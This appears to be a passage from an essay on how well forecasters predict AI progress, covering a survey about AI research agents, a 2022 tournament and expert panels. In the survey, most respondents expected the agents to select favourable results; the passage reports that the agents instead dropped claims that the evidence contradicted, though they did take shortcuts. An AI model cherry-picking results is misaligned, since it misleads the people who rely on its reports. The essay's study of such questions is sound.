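Hardly any of these records concern open-ended research. The closest test is a survey of twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. Before showing them any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked them to predict what would happen in the shadow evaluations. The respondents received a full description of the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, and they gave a 60% chance that the agents would produce something of interest to the original authors.

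Both papers failed, so the 30% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.09. Each grader found minor results of interest, so the 60% forecast earns 0.16. These are respectable scores, but two papers are too few to show that 30% was right. If each paper had a 30% chance of success, both would fail 49% of the time, and if each had a 5% chance, both would fail 90% of the time. The result therefore favours 5% over 30%, but by less than two to one.

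On the yes-or-no questions, nine of eleven respondents expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but the agents solved every engineering problem except one bug in the scaffold. Seven of eleven expected the agents to select favourable results, but the agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Ten of twelve correctly expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take, and seven of eleven correctly expected obvious formatting faults.

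The respondents thus underestimated the agents' engineering but mostly anticipated their poor judgement. This resembles the wider record, in which forecasters underestimated AI on tasks with clear right answers. But these are only one small group's forecasts about two projects, and the answers were not independent, since people who read the same description of a scaffold tend to make the same mistake. Asking for a probability on each question would have shown whether the nine were nearly certain of failure or thought it only slightly more likely than not.

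### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

If people who forecast well over one or two years also forecast well over ten, their records could help settle arguments about the more distant future. The 2022 tournament gives no support for this so far. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold clearly different views from the least accurate.

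The long-run estimates remain untested, so the comparison could show only whether good short-run forecasters lean towards one side. The test was also weak, because with 169 people a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. If lasting skill explained only 30% of the differences in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3), too small to be significant.

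Someone who expects rapid automation could also object that most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. On the four AI outcomes, the domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. That seems a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about AI. But the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and their forecasts there were less accurate. The experts may simply expect technology to advance quickly, which would explain both results.

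The year-long survey that Epoch AI analysed had more questions about AI, but neither the people who expected human-level AI early nor those who expected it late did clearly better. A difference as large as the one between their benchmark scores would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

More benchmark questions might not have helped. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades, disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. They could make the same forecast for every benchmark, and so get the same scores, but still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Short-run questions can test their views only if they cover the disputed step from benchmark performance to human-level AI, such as whether an agent that excels at benchmarks can also choose a research question worth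 a month of work.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such questions by asking the opponents. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other put it at 0.12%. Together, they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The METR pilot described earlier did something similar for the dispute over faster AI progress, and month-long research projects emerged as the most promising test.

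It isn't clear how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts extend further into the future. *Forecasters*, an essay on open problems in forecasting, cites evidence that people do worse on long-term questions and points out that they get less feedback on them. Prieto found no difference in accuracy between AI questions that resolved within a year and those that took about two. These findings are compatible because two years is still short, but neither shows how accurate a forecast made in 2026 about 2031 will be.

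The tournament will provide better evidence when its next set of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. Not all of the questions will be informative. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he doesn't, there will be almost no evidence in the superforecasters' favor, because they gave that outcome only 1.09 times the probability that experts did (0.99/0.91). If he does, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine.

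The institute's expert panel, which answers new questions every month according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), should give results sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute says that in the spring of 2026 panellists predicted both how METR's measure of task length would change in the near term and when AGI would arrive. The institute can score the near-term forecasts first and check whether the most accurate panellists expect AGI earlier or later than the rest. It will take much longer to learn whether those panellists are also right about AGI, but their forecasts for 2030 can be scored within five years.
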